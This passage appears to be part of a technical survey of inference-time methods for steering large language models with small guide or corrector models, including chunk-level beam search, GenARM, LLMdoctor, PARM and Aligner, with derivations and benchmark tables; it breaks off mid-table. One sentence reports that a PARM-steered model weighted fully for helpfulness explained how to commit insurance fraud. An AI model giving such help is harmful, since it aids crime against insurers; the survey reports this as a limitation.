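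$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term is a reward for one token, and the terms so far add up to a score for an unfinished text.

Suppose the target generates two candidate chunks. Chunk A has probability 0.02 under the tuned guide and 0.01 under the untuned one, so its score is $\ln 2\approx+0.69$. Chunk B has probabilities 0.05 and 0.10, so its score is $-0.69$. The search keeps A because the score measures only how tuning changed each chunk's probability, and tuning made A more probable and B less probable. The tuned guide still gives B two and a half times A's probability, perhaps because B is a stock phrase that both guides predict easily.

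Tuning compares whole answers, so it isn't obvious that single-token rewards mean anything. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tuned a 2.8B model with DPO on comparisons of whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary about a job applicant who had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position, and changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The token rewards changed at the two altered details and hardly moved elsewhere. This is a qualitative result from a few examples, but it suggests that tuning on whole answers can teach a model which words make an answer worse.

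### Why the running total says something about the ending

In many search problems a good running total predicts the outcome badly. A chess player who has captured more pieces may be one move from losing. Zhou and colleagues argue that the running total is more trustworthy here, and the reason is an identity that holds for any two language models. Let $y'$ be an unfinished text and $z$ an ending for it. Then

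$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y')}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y'z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'z\mid x)}\right]$$

This follows from the sum given earlier for logit arithmetic, where the ratios average one over texts that the untuned guide writes. When that guide writes the endings, they therefore leave the ratio of $y'$ unchanged on average. So the finished answers that begin with chunk A have an average ratio of exactly 2, the same as chunk A itself.

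Zhou and colleagues reach the same place through reinforcement learning, building on Rafailov and colleagues. In that field the value of a position is the reward one can still expect from it under the best play. Here the best play is that of a small model which pays the KL penalty for moving away from the untuned guide. They show that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}=V^*(x,y')-V^*(x)$$

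where $V^*(x,y')$ is the value of the unfinished text and $V^*(x)$ that of the bare prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by their running totals ranks them by value. *TreeBoN* (2024), another method that searches over partial answers, uses the same partial sum to estimate a final reward.

The argument's weak point is that both versions assume a small model writes the ending, but in weak-to-strong search the large target model writes it.

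Suppose chunk A, with its ratio of 2, can lead to a clear ending or a muddled one. The untuned guide writes each half the time, and the tuned guide writes the clear one 95% of the time. The finished answers then have ratios of 3.8 and 0.2, which average to A's ratio of 2, and scores of +1.34 and −1.61. Suppose also that the guides agree on every ending after B, so B's score stays at −0.69. If the target writes the muddled ending 90% of the time after A, its answers will score −1.3 on average, lower than B's, and the search should have kept B. Sampling several endings partly solves this problem. If the target writes four endings after A, there is a 34% chance that at least one is clear, and with sixteen endings the chance is 81%.

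Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not reach the value given by $V^*$. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to address this with a proof. It assumes that the small tuned model's probability for every answer is proportional to the large tuned model's probability raised to some power $\alpha$, and that the same holds, with the same $\alpha$, for the two untuned models. The small pair's reward is then $\alpha$ times the large pair's, plus a constant, so both rank all answers identically. But this assumes away most of the difference between the models. A small model that can't tell which city a cellist was born in would have to rank the cities exactly as a large model does. For real models, Ding and colleagues add an error term and find that the small pair picks well when its errors vary less across candidates than the true reward does. This is reasonable,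 but only experiments can show whether real models meet that condition.

### Chunk-level beam search

The search procedure, chunk-level beam search, has three settings. The beam width $W$ is the number of partial answers the program keeps. The target writes $K$ continuations, or successors, for each partial answer, and each continuation is a chunk of $L$ tokens.

With $W=2$, $K=2$ and $L=30$, the program starts from two empty answers. The target writes two 30-token chunks for each, which makes four partial answers. The pair scores all four from their first token, and the program keeps the best two, which may both come from the same parent. The target extends these, and the cycle repeats until every kept answer is complete. The program returns the one with the highest score.

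Two familiar methods are special cases. If $W=1$ and the chunk is as long as the answer, the target writes $K$ complete answers and the pair picks one, which is best-of-n. If $L=1$ and the program tries every token in the vocabulary instead of sampling, the result is ordinary token-level beam search on the implicit reward.

In the second case, the program tries every token instead of sampling from the target, so nothing keeps the text close to what the target would write. Zhou and colleagues note that the score would then have to include the target's own log-probabilities, which may not be available for a closed model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) tried beam search on a token-level score of this type. The beams tended to collapse, adding more of them didn't always help, and the score difference could override an obvious next word. The search was more stable when the score was applied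 only where the model was uncertain about the next token.

Sampling a limited number of chunks limits how far the search can stray from the target model. With $W=1$, a chunk can be chosen only if it is among the $K$ samples, so the search can make it at most $K$ times as probable as it is under the target alone. Each further chunk multiplies the limit by $K$. With $K=4$, picking among four complete answers can raise a text's probability by a factor of 4 at most, but ten successive picks can raise it by up to $4^{10}$, about a million. Shorter chunks therefore let the pair steer much harder. Zhou and colleagues warn that hard steering can lead to over-optimisation.

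### Tests with GPT-2 as the guide

Zhou and colleagues first ran tests on two tasks where they could measure quality directly, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts. For reviews, the quality measure, or gold reward, was the log-odds that a sentiment classifier assigned to "positive". For summaries, it came from a Llama-2-7B model that was trained on human comparisons and agreed with held-out human choices 73.6% of the time.

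The guides were 124-million-weight GPT-2 models. The researchers labeled pairs of texts with the gold reward, then trained GPT-2 on both texts in each pair with supervised fine-tuning. They kept this model as the untuned guide and trained it further with DPO on the same pairs to produce the tuned guide. The targets were pretrained models ranging from GPT-2 Large (774M) to Llama-3-8B, which is about 65 times the guide's size. Every target used the same settings, $W=4$, $K=4$ and $L=5$, and the baseline was best-of-16, which uses the same amount of sampling.

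On summaries, search beat best-of-n and logit arithmetic by wide margins and nearly matched tuning the target models directly. On film reviews, logit arithmetic beat search on the GPT-2 targets that share the guide's vocabulary, the only ones it could run on. The researchers reported the best of five settings for logit arithmetic, which was the strongest, but did not tune the search's settings. They suggest that changing a review's tone mostly means swapping single words, such as "hate" for "love", while good summaries depend on longer stretches of text.

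Tests of the three settings fit this explanation. With the product $WK$ held fixed, the best setting for reviews was $W=1$, $K=16$, which keeps only the leading candidate and samples many continuations of it. For summaries it was $W=8$, $K=2$, which keeps eight candidates and samples two continuations of each. Short chunks worked best for reviews and medium ones for summaries. Apparently a review's tone so far predicts its final tone well, while a summary that starts well can still leave out the main point.

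Ding and colleagues repeated both tests with their own GPT-2 guides and gold reward model for summaries. They used the same search settings and added newer targets:

| Target | Reviews: alone | Best-of-16 | Search | Summaries: alone | Best-of-16 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.95 | 4.03 | 4.70 | −0.60 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.51 | 3.63 | 4.35 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
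| Llama-2-7B | 2.05 | 3.76 | 4.48 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.85 | 4.43 | 4.52 | 2.14 | 1.81 | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.25 | 3.98 | 4.53 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.26 | 3.95 | 4.36 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.66 |

(Gold reward, higher is better. The tuned guide alone scored 4.09 on reviews and 0.12 on summaries.)

On the review task, search beat best-of-16 on every target and closed 85% to 102% of the gap to direct tuning with DPO on the five targets for which Ding and colleagues report both. But the tuned GPT-2 that guided the search was much better at this task than any unsteered target.

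On summaries, the search did worse than the rival method except with the two GPT-2 targets. A guide that scored 0.12 raised Llama-3-8B from 1.57 to 1.89, which is weak-to-strong improvement. The same guide slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score and lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's by more than a third. Ding and colleagues were testing the rival method and didn't tune the search for these targets, so the search might do better with other settings. Even so, the wide margins of the original test did not carry over to every target.

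The gold reward also misses some faults. In one sample Zhou and colleagues published, a woman asks for advice about her boyfriend of nine months. The summary Llama-2-7B wrote under search has her saying that she can't imagine life without him. She wrote nothing like that in her post, yet the gold reward scored this summary 2.80 and the unsteered one 1.98.

### Following instructions

The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, with large models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues trained no new models for it. They guided the search with two published 7B pairs: Zephyr-7B-beta with the model it was tuned from, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B with Tulu-2-7B. Zephyr-7B-beta and Tulu-2-DPO-7B had length-controlled win rates of 13.2% and 9.5% against GPT-4 Turbo.

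| Target (length-controlled win rate, %) | Alone | Best-of-n, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-n, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

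The 7B and 8B targets used $W=K=4$ and the others used $W=K=2$, and best-of-n always had the same number of samples. Chunks were 30 tokens long, except for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, where Zhou and colleagues used 100 tokens because its interface stores nothing between calls and the whole text must be reprocessed for each new chunk.

Every target improved under both guides. The Tulu result is more surprising because DPO had barely changed that guide's own length-controlled win rate, from 9.0% to 9.5%. Even so, guiding Llama-3-70B-Instruct with the difference between the tuned and untuned versions raised its win rate by 4.7 points. A pair of small models can evidently provide a useful preference signal even when tuning barely improves the small model's own writing.

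Best-of-n accounts for much of the gain in some rows. With Zephyr, it supplied 2.2 of the 3.5 points on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 3.6 of the 4.1 on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Search adds 0.5 to 3.5 points over best-of-n. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 35% is up to 1.7 points, so chance could explain many of these margins individually. But search beat best-of-n in all ten comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance even if the comparisons share their prompts. Length also accounts for part of the improvement. Without the length correction, the Tulu guide's gain on Llama-3-70B-Instruct would be 7.6 points instead of 4.7.

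When Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary beam search using the four Llama targets' own probabilities, win rates changed by at most one point in either direction. The improvement therefore comes from the pair's scores.

Logit arithmetic could run only on the Llama 2 targets, where its win rates stayed within about a point of those of the unsteered models. On Llama-2-70B-chat with the Tulu guide, two separate reward models scored its answers slightly above the search's, but GPT-4 Turbo rated the search's answers higher.

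### Later tests and open questions

Four months later, the same group ran the search again on partly different targets in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), using $W=K=2$ and the Tulu pair. The win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 19.5% to 22.8%, and that of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct from 25.6% to 28.6%. Llama-2-70B-chat rose from 16.9% to 18.6%, a gain of 1.6 points compared with 2.9 in the first paper. Its unsteered win rate also differed by 0.7 points between the two papers, which gives an idea of the noise.

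They also tried a different scorer, a small value model trained to predict a finished answer's reward from its opening. In the fairest comparison, both scorers started from Llama-2-7B and learned from the same preference data. The value model did better on all four targets, by 1 to 4 points:

| Target (length-controlled win rate, %) | Alone | Search with implicit reward | Search with trained value model |
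|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.0 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.9 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 28.8 | 31.6 |

Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they have no theory to explain this. The value model's training didn't involve the target's endings either, so a better match to the target can't be the reason. Implicit rewards might have a more general weakness. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared rewards read off DPO-tuned models of 2B to 7B with explicitly trained reward models, and the implicit ones consistently did worse. The main advantage of the implicit reward is that any published pair provides it without further training. Someone who has to train a guide anyway has little reason to choose it for ranking chunks.

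Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method works when the untuned guide is a raw pretrained model. In their tests, the guide without preference tuning had always been through supervised fine-tuning, so the two guides differed only in preference tuning. Ding and colleagues tried Llama-3.2-1B before and after all of its instruction tuning, on eight target models of 7B and 8B parameters, with two reward models as judges. Search improved on the unaided target in 11 of 16 comparisons, but in only 5 of 16 with a Qwen2.5-0.5B pair. By both judges' scores, tuning had improved the small Qwen model much less than the small Llama model, which may explain why the Qwen pair helped less often.

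Ding and colleagues' own method used the same scores and beat the unaided target in 16 of 16 comparisons with the Llama pair and 13 of 16 with the Qwen pair. It replaces the beam with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. This search can return to a branch it set aside earlier, whereas a beam search drops rejected text for good. It chooses where to look next by adding a bonus to each branch's score. The bonus is larger for rarely visited branches to which the target gives high probability, and larger still where the target spreads its probability over many continuations. When the budget runs out, the method ranks the finished answers by the pair's scores for the whole text. The researchers report the best of several settings for their method on the sentiment and summary tasks, which makes its results look somewhat better. All the models in these later tests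 date from 2024 or earlier.

The other large open question is whether the search helps on tasks with right answers. The log ratio can rank reasoning steps if the models behind it are trained for that. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, a 2024 paper, trained models on whole solutions to maths problems and computed a reward for each intermediate step from the same ratio. This outperformed the baselines on MATH, and adding labels for individual steps did not improve it further. However, those models learned from correct and incorrect solutions, whereas the chat guides in weak-to-strong search learned only which answers people, or models used in their place, prefer.

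## The case for training a small guide for the job

A borrowed pair is convenient because someone else has already trained it, but its developers tuned the small model to write good answers by itself, and the score that steers a larger model is a by-product. In the test described above, a small value model trained for the purpose ranked chunks better than the implicit reward on all four targets. Since 2024, several groups have gone further and trained small models solely to score the target's next token.

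### Why whole-answer reward models misjudge unfinished text

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the general rule for this kind of steering as

$$\text{score}(y_t)=\log\pi_{\text{target}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+w\,r(x,y_{\le t})$$

where $y_t$ is a candidate for the next token, $r$ is a reward for the text up to and including it, and $w$ is the strength. The difficulty is finding a good $r$.

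The simplest guide is an ordinary reward model, which the 2024 method ARGS uses. But such a model has learned only from finished answers, and an opening such as "However" can lead to a good answer or a bad one. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, found that ARGS produced gibberish on AlpacaEval at its usual strength of 1.5 and had to lower the strength to 0.4. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Qwen3-1.7B's answers to AlpacaEval prompts averaged 1.81 without steering and −9.57 with ARGS, as scored by a separate reward model.

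Another approach is to let the target continue the text after each candidate token and then score the result. Transfer-Q does this for ten candidates per token. To save time, it generates only 20 tokens for each, so the reward model is usually still scoring unfinished text.

### A reward model that is itself a language model

Xu and colleagues' solution, the autoregressive reward model, defines the reward of an answer as the log-probability that a small language model $\pi_r$ gives it:

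$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The sum supplies a reward for every token. Training uses ordinary preference pairs, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\big[\log\pi_r(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_r(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which ordinary reward models also use to turn a score gap into a chance of winning, and $\beta_r$ scales the gap. If the guide gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, then with $\beta_r=0.1$ the scaled gap is 1 and the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is 73%. Training widens the gap by making the preferred answer's tokens more probable and the rejected answer's tokens less probable.

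At each step of writing, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the products to add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{target}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger steering. Suppose the target gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the guide gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the products are 0.12, 0.18 and 0.02, which normalize to steered probabilities of about 0.38, 0.56 and 0.06.

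In principle, requiring the reward to be a log-probability loses no generality. Subtracting $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$, where the sum runs over all possible answers $z$, turns any reward $r$ into a valid log-probability. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so the ranking of answers and the best steered model stay the same.

That proof covers whole answers, but the token-by-token rule takes the same shortcut as logit arithmetic. For logit arithmetic, the error disappears when the target is the pair's own untuned model. The autoregressive reward model has no such case, because there is no untuned model to divide by. Xu and colleagues point to a theory of how people state preferences under which each token's reward already reflects its effect on everything that follows. But the theory assumes that an ideal writer produces the rest of the text, and here, as in weak-to-strong search,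 the target writes it.

Without the division, an autoregressive reward model that starts as a copy of an ordinary small model would change the target's predictions even if it had learned nothing from the preference data. With a pair, the difference would be zero and the predictions would stay the same. If the reward model agreed exactly with the target in the example above, multiplying their probabilities would raise the top token's probability from 0.6 to 0.78. Some of the effect of steering could therefore come from making the text more predictable.

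### Tests of GenARM

In the first test, guide and target were both 7B models built on LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023. A GPT-4 judge compared answers to 300 prompts with those of the same model tuned directly by DPO. Two years later Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, reported the same comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Method | What scores the next token | Score against DPO, GPT-4 (%) | Score against DPO, GPT-4o (%) | Seconds to write 128 tokens |
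|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Whole-answer reward model, on the unfinished text | 26.9 | 26.2 | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | The same, after 20 more tokens | 33.7 | 33.4 | 130.5 |
| CARDS | The same, on short segments | 41.9 | 41.6 | 87.1 |
| GenARM | Autoregressive reward model | 51.4 | 52.3 | 7.3 |

(Ties count as half a win, so 50% is parity.)

The sampling error with 300 prompts is about three points, so GenARM performs about as well as DPO and much better than the methods that use whole-answer reward models.

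The weak-to-strong test used the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, a 2023 model family, as targets. These versions had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning. Xu and colleagues trained one 7B guide on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and used it with all three targets. They compared it with ARGS, best-of-16 with a 7B whole-answer reward model, and the published Tulu 2 models that Ai2 had tuned with DPO at each size. The reference opponent on AlpacaEval was Tulu-2-7B, the smallest target, instead of the usual GPT-4 Turbo.

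GenARM beat ARGS and best-of-16 at every size. It also beat DPO at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B, and closed more than 70% of the gap to it at 70B, with and without the length correction. DPO was easy to beat at 7B because it had raised the model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by only half a point. The 70B result matters most, although Xu and colleagues ran both 70B models in compressed form to save memory.

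The result is weaker when the reference is GPT-4, a stronger model. GenARM then closed just over 60% of the length-controlled gap at 70B and 50% of the uncorrected one. On the length-controlled measure, best-of-16 beat both GenARM and the DPO-tuned 70B model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, which the length correction rewards. GenARM did win every direct comparison with best-of-16, and it writes one answer where best-of-16 writes sixteen, but the ranking of the two methods isn't secure because it changes with the reference model.

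### LLMdoctor: rewarding only the tokens that matter

Shen and colleagues object that GenARM learns from one label per answer and has to spread that label over all the answer's tokens. A neutral word such as "and" can get a high reward just because it appeared in a preferred answer.

Before training the guide, their method looks for the tokens that matter. It gives a model two sets of instructions, one to be thorough and helpful, the other to act as a lazy assistant that loses points for explaining anything. For each token of an answer in the preference data, it measures how much the token's log-probability differs between the two. It divides this difference by the average difference across the answer, converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and sets scores of 0.5 or less to zero. With the published settings, a token gets no reward if its difference is less than about 27% of the average.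 The remaining tokens get a positive reward in preferred answers and a negative one in rejected answers.

Training assigns a value to every unfinished text and pushes the guide to make the probability of writing any stretch of text equal the value after the stretch divided by the value before it. A 100-token answer contains 5,050 such stretches, so it provides far more training signal than a single label. At run time, the method multiplies the guide's probabilities by the target model's, as in GenARM.

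On the 300-prompt comparison, with a 7B guide and a 7B target, LLMdoctor scored 61.0% against DPO and 62.1% against GenARM. Its score against DPO fell to 53.2% without the consistency rule and to 56.6% without the 0.5 cut-off.

The weak-to-strong test repeated Xu and colleagues' set-up, again with Tulu-2-7B as the reference opponent. The 70B target steered by a 7B guide had a length-controlled win rate of 82.5%, and the 70B model tuned directly with DPO had 82.0%. With 805 prompts the standard error is up to 1.4 points, so this is a tie, which is impressive for a method that never trains the 70B model. But both models beat Tulu-2-7B about four times out of five, which makes it a poor opponent for detecting a difference between them, and GenARM closed a smaller share of the gap when the opponent was GPT-4.

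Shen and colleagues also argue that methods like GenARM have limited performance because the steered target ends up imitating the guide. Their proof covers only the limit in which guidance strength grows without bound. In that limit, the product of probabilities collapses onto the guide's most probable token, but LLMdoctor's own decoding rule is the same kind of product and would collapse too. At the strength they use, 0.8, the target's predictions still affect the output.

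### Steering only where the target is uncertain

*Sparse Junction Steering* uses a value model, which outputs one number for the text so far. The method scores each of the target model's ten most probable next tokens and multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is that token's score and a larger $\beta$ means stronger steering.

Earlier methods trained the guide to predict the finished answer's reward from every position in the answer. The target is the same number at every position, so the guide's values barely vary after the first few tokens and give little help in choosing the next one. The 2026 method requires only that the values average to the reward over the whole answer. In one test, the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" a quarter of the way through answers. The new guide's values for the inserted tokens were 4.5 standard deviations below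 those of the surrounding text, compared with 1.2 for a guide trained the old way. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen3-1.7B steered at every token scored 5.53 with the new guide and 3.13 with the old one.

The guide only needs to act where the target is uncertain. The program computes the entropy of the target's prediction, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is zero when the target is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. It uses the guide only when the entropy is above a threshold, and a threshold near 1 worked best across models. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 and one among three has 1.10, so the guide acts roughly where the target's probability is spread over three or more tokens. Steering at random tokens, or only at the start of the answer, worked less well overall.

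The best intervention rate, the share of tokens at which the guide acts, was usually between 20% and 80% when the guide was the same size as its target. It was often lower with smaller guides (4B for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, 3B for Llama-3.1-8B). This may be because a smaller guide's scores contain more errors, which do less harm when the guide acts on fewer tokens.

In these tests, a reward model from the Skywork series scores each answer directly, without comparing it to a reference answer. Another model from the same series supplied the training rewards, so the two may share biases. GPT-4o therefore also rated a sample of 100 answers per benchmark, though only for guides as large as their targets. For Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, steering every token raised the Skywork score from 2.39 to 9.70 but raised GPT-4o's rating only from 7.17 to 7.18 on a ten-point scale. Sparse steering raised GPT-4o's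 rating to 7.69. These ratings are evidence for steering fewer tokens, but they also show how much the size of a gain can depend on the scorer.

### One guide with adjustable preferences

Users may want different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM can provide this with one guide per goal, each raised to its own power in the product, but it then has to run every guide at every token. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train a single guide that takes the desired weights as an input and adjusts a small part of its own parameters to match. They used a 7B PARM guide to steer Alpaca-65B, and two open reward models scored the answers at eleven settings of the weights. PARM reached a hypervolume, which grows as the available trade-offs between the two goals improve, of 121.7, compared with 114.8 for GenARM and 96.6 for a method that steers with small DPO-tuned models.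 PARM's answers also followed the requested weights more closely. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, simplify the design further by sharing one set of parameters across all goals, and report better results than PARM. Adjustable weights can also allow harmful answers. With all the weight on helpfulness, a 7B model steered by PARM explained how to commit insurance fraud.

### What training adds to a borrowed pair

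Neither the GenARM nor the LLMdoctor experiments include the most useful comparison, which is to add the difference between the logits of Tulu-2-7B's DPO-tuned version and those of Tulu-2-7B itself to the 70B target's logits. Ai2 tuned that version on a filtered form of UltraFeedback, and Xu and colleagues also started from Tulu-2-7B and used UltraFeedback to train their guide, so the comparison would have shown how much the special training contributes. PARM's lead over small DPO-tuned guides is indirect evidence that training for the job helps.

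Training a small guide for the job lets developers run one small model beside the target instead of two, and choose the preferences instead of accepting those of a published model. Xu and colleagues trained their 7B guide for the first test in about 3.4 hours, 4% longer than an ordinary reward model of the same size took. The same model can guide larger models in its family without retraining.

A target model with a different vocabulary needs a new guide, unless the program converts between vocabularies. GenARM also needs another guide for each new goal, while PARM requires retraining its single guide on all the goals together.

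Most of the target models are also old. LLaMA, Alpaca, Tulu 2 and Llama 2 all date from 2023, and all but Llama 2's chat model lacked preference tuning, which left plenty of room for improvement. The exception is the sparse-steering tests, which used Qwen3 models from 2025 with up to 14 billion parameters. The relative gains were smaller on the Qwen3 models that had already been through full post-training.

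## The case that correcting an answer is easier than writing one

Unlike guides, which act while the target is writing, correctors edit its finished draft. The argument for waiting for the draft is that editing takes less ability than writing. The draft already contains the target's knowledge and its plan for the answer, so a small model can copy most of it and change only what is wrong.

However, the user sees only the corrector's text. If the small model miscopies the target's answer or changes something that was right, the user is worse off than with the target alone.

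### Small correctors before Aligner

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, split the work between two models. The target $\pi$ writes a draft $y_0$ for prompt $x$, and a corrector $\mu$ turns the draft into a final answer $y$. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the drafts that could lead to it:

$$\pi'(y\mid x)=\sum_{y_0}\mu(y\mid y_0,x)\,\pi(y_0\mid x)$$

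Few datasets contain corrections, so they made their own. They sampled many answers to each question, scored them automatically, and paired worse answers with better ones. Training then picked a pair $(y,y')$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\alpha\,(v(y')-v(y))\,+\,\beta\,s(y,y')}$$

where $v$ is the score, $s$ measures how similar the two answers are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. This favours pairs in which the second answer scores much higher but reads much the same, so the corrector learns to make small changes.

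In a detoxification test, GPT-2's most toxic continuation of each prompt had an average toxicity of 0.53 on its own, 0.31 under DExperts and 0.17 after correction. The corrected text was also nearly as fluent as GPT-2's own, with a perplexity of 11.8 compared with 11.3, while DExperts raised perplexity to 25.2.

Training the same small model to write answers and to correct them directly tests whether correcting is easier. Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, using a model with 250 million weights. The model saw only the input when writing, but also saw five drafts from a larger model when correcting. The larger model was Google's PaLM-62B, except in translation, where it was the 2.9B model XGLM.

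| Task (measure, higher is better) | Small model writing | Large model alone | Small model correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing grammar (F0.5) | 59.4 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Describing restaurants from data (ROUGE-L) | 52.8 | 45.6 | 53.4 |
| One-sentence news summaries (ROUGE-2) | 17.0 | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| English to German translation (BLEU) | 23.3 | 17.3 | 25.2 |

The corrector beat the large model on every task, but the fairer comparison is with the same small model writing alone. Against that baseline, the drafts added between 0.6 and 3.1 points on three tasks and slightly lowered the score on the fourth, summarization, which Vernikos and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the drafts. Drafts helped most when training data was scarce. With 1,000 examples of grammar correction, the corrector scored 15 points higher than the small model writing alone, although with that little data both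 did worse than PaLM alone.

In *SLMFix*, Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference on scripts for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically. They trained a small model to write scripts from a description, and 49% of its scripts passed a validity check. When they trained a 0.5B model the same way to repair a larger model's faulty scripts, 94% of the combined system's scripts passed. The check covers grammar and argument types, not whether the script does what the user wanted.

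### Aligner: learning to copy, then to change

Ji and colleagues' Aligner extends the idea from narrow tasks to general conversation. Each training example contains a question, a draft answer and a corrected answer. They collected 27,000 questions, had open models of 7B to 33B parameters answer them, and had the drafts revised to be more helpful, harmless and honest. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, paid annotators 27%, and Llama-2-70B-Chat 7%. Drafts that already met the standard stayed unchanged. Ji and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Llama to make as few changes as possible and include no outside information.

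The corrector trains in two stages. In the warm-up, it trains on triples in which the "correction" is the draft itself, so it learns to copy. It then trains on the real triples and learns when and how to change the draft. Ji and colleagues tried warm-ups on 2% to 50% of the data and found that they improved the final corrector, although the best share was hard to determine.

The loss is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the draft added to the input:

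$$\mathcal{L}(\mu)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\mu(y_c\mid y_o,x)\right]$$

Here $y_o$ is the original draft and $y_c$ the corrected one. The loss is small when the corrector gives high probability to the right correction of each draft.

### What the loss guarantees

The loss concerns only the corrector, but the aim is for the target and corrector together to write $y_c$. Ji and colleagues connect the two with a bound. The sum over drafts contains only non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as the single term for $y_o$:

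$$\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\ge\;\mu(y_c\mid y_o,x)\,\pi(y_o\mid x)$$

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

$$-\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\le\;-\log\mu(y_c\mid y_o,x)\;-\;\log\pi(y_o\mid x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the corrector, so the training loss can omit it. Lowering that loss lowers an upper bound on the combined system's error.

That limit is very loose. If a draft has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the target, the whole draft has a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the last term is about 69. If the corrector gives $y_c$ a probability of 0.5 regardless of the draft, the combined system writes $y_c$ half the time. Its error is then 0.69, while the bound is about 70. Training can therefore lower the loss by a few units without necessarily changing the error it is meant to control.

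A better argument uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If the drafts come from the target itself and share one ideal answer $y_c$, then

$$-\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y_o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[-\log\mu(y_c\mid y_o,x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is exactly the training loss, but this holds only when the drafts come from the model being corrected. Aligner was trained on drafts from open models and then corrected GPT-4 and Claude 2, so neither bound is very informative about those cases.

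### Tests on eleven targets

Ji and colleagues trained correctors of 2B, 7B and 13B and used each one, without further training, to correct answers from eleven target models. GPT-4 and human raters compared each corrected answer with its draft. The score is the number of comparisons the correction won minus the number it lost, divided by the total. A score of 10% could mean 55 wins and 45 losses in 100 comparisons, or 10 wins and 90 ties.

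Results for the 7B corrector on six of the targets, with the average over all eleven, were:

| Test (net % of comparisons won) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | Alpaca-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Average of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
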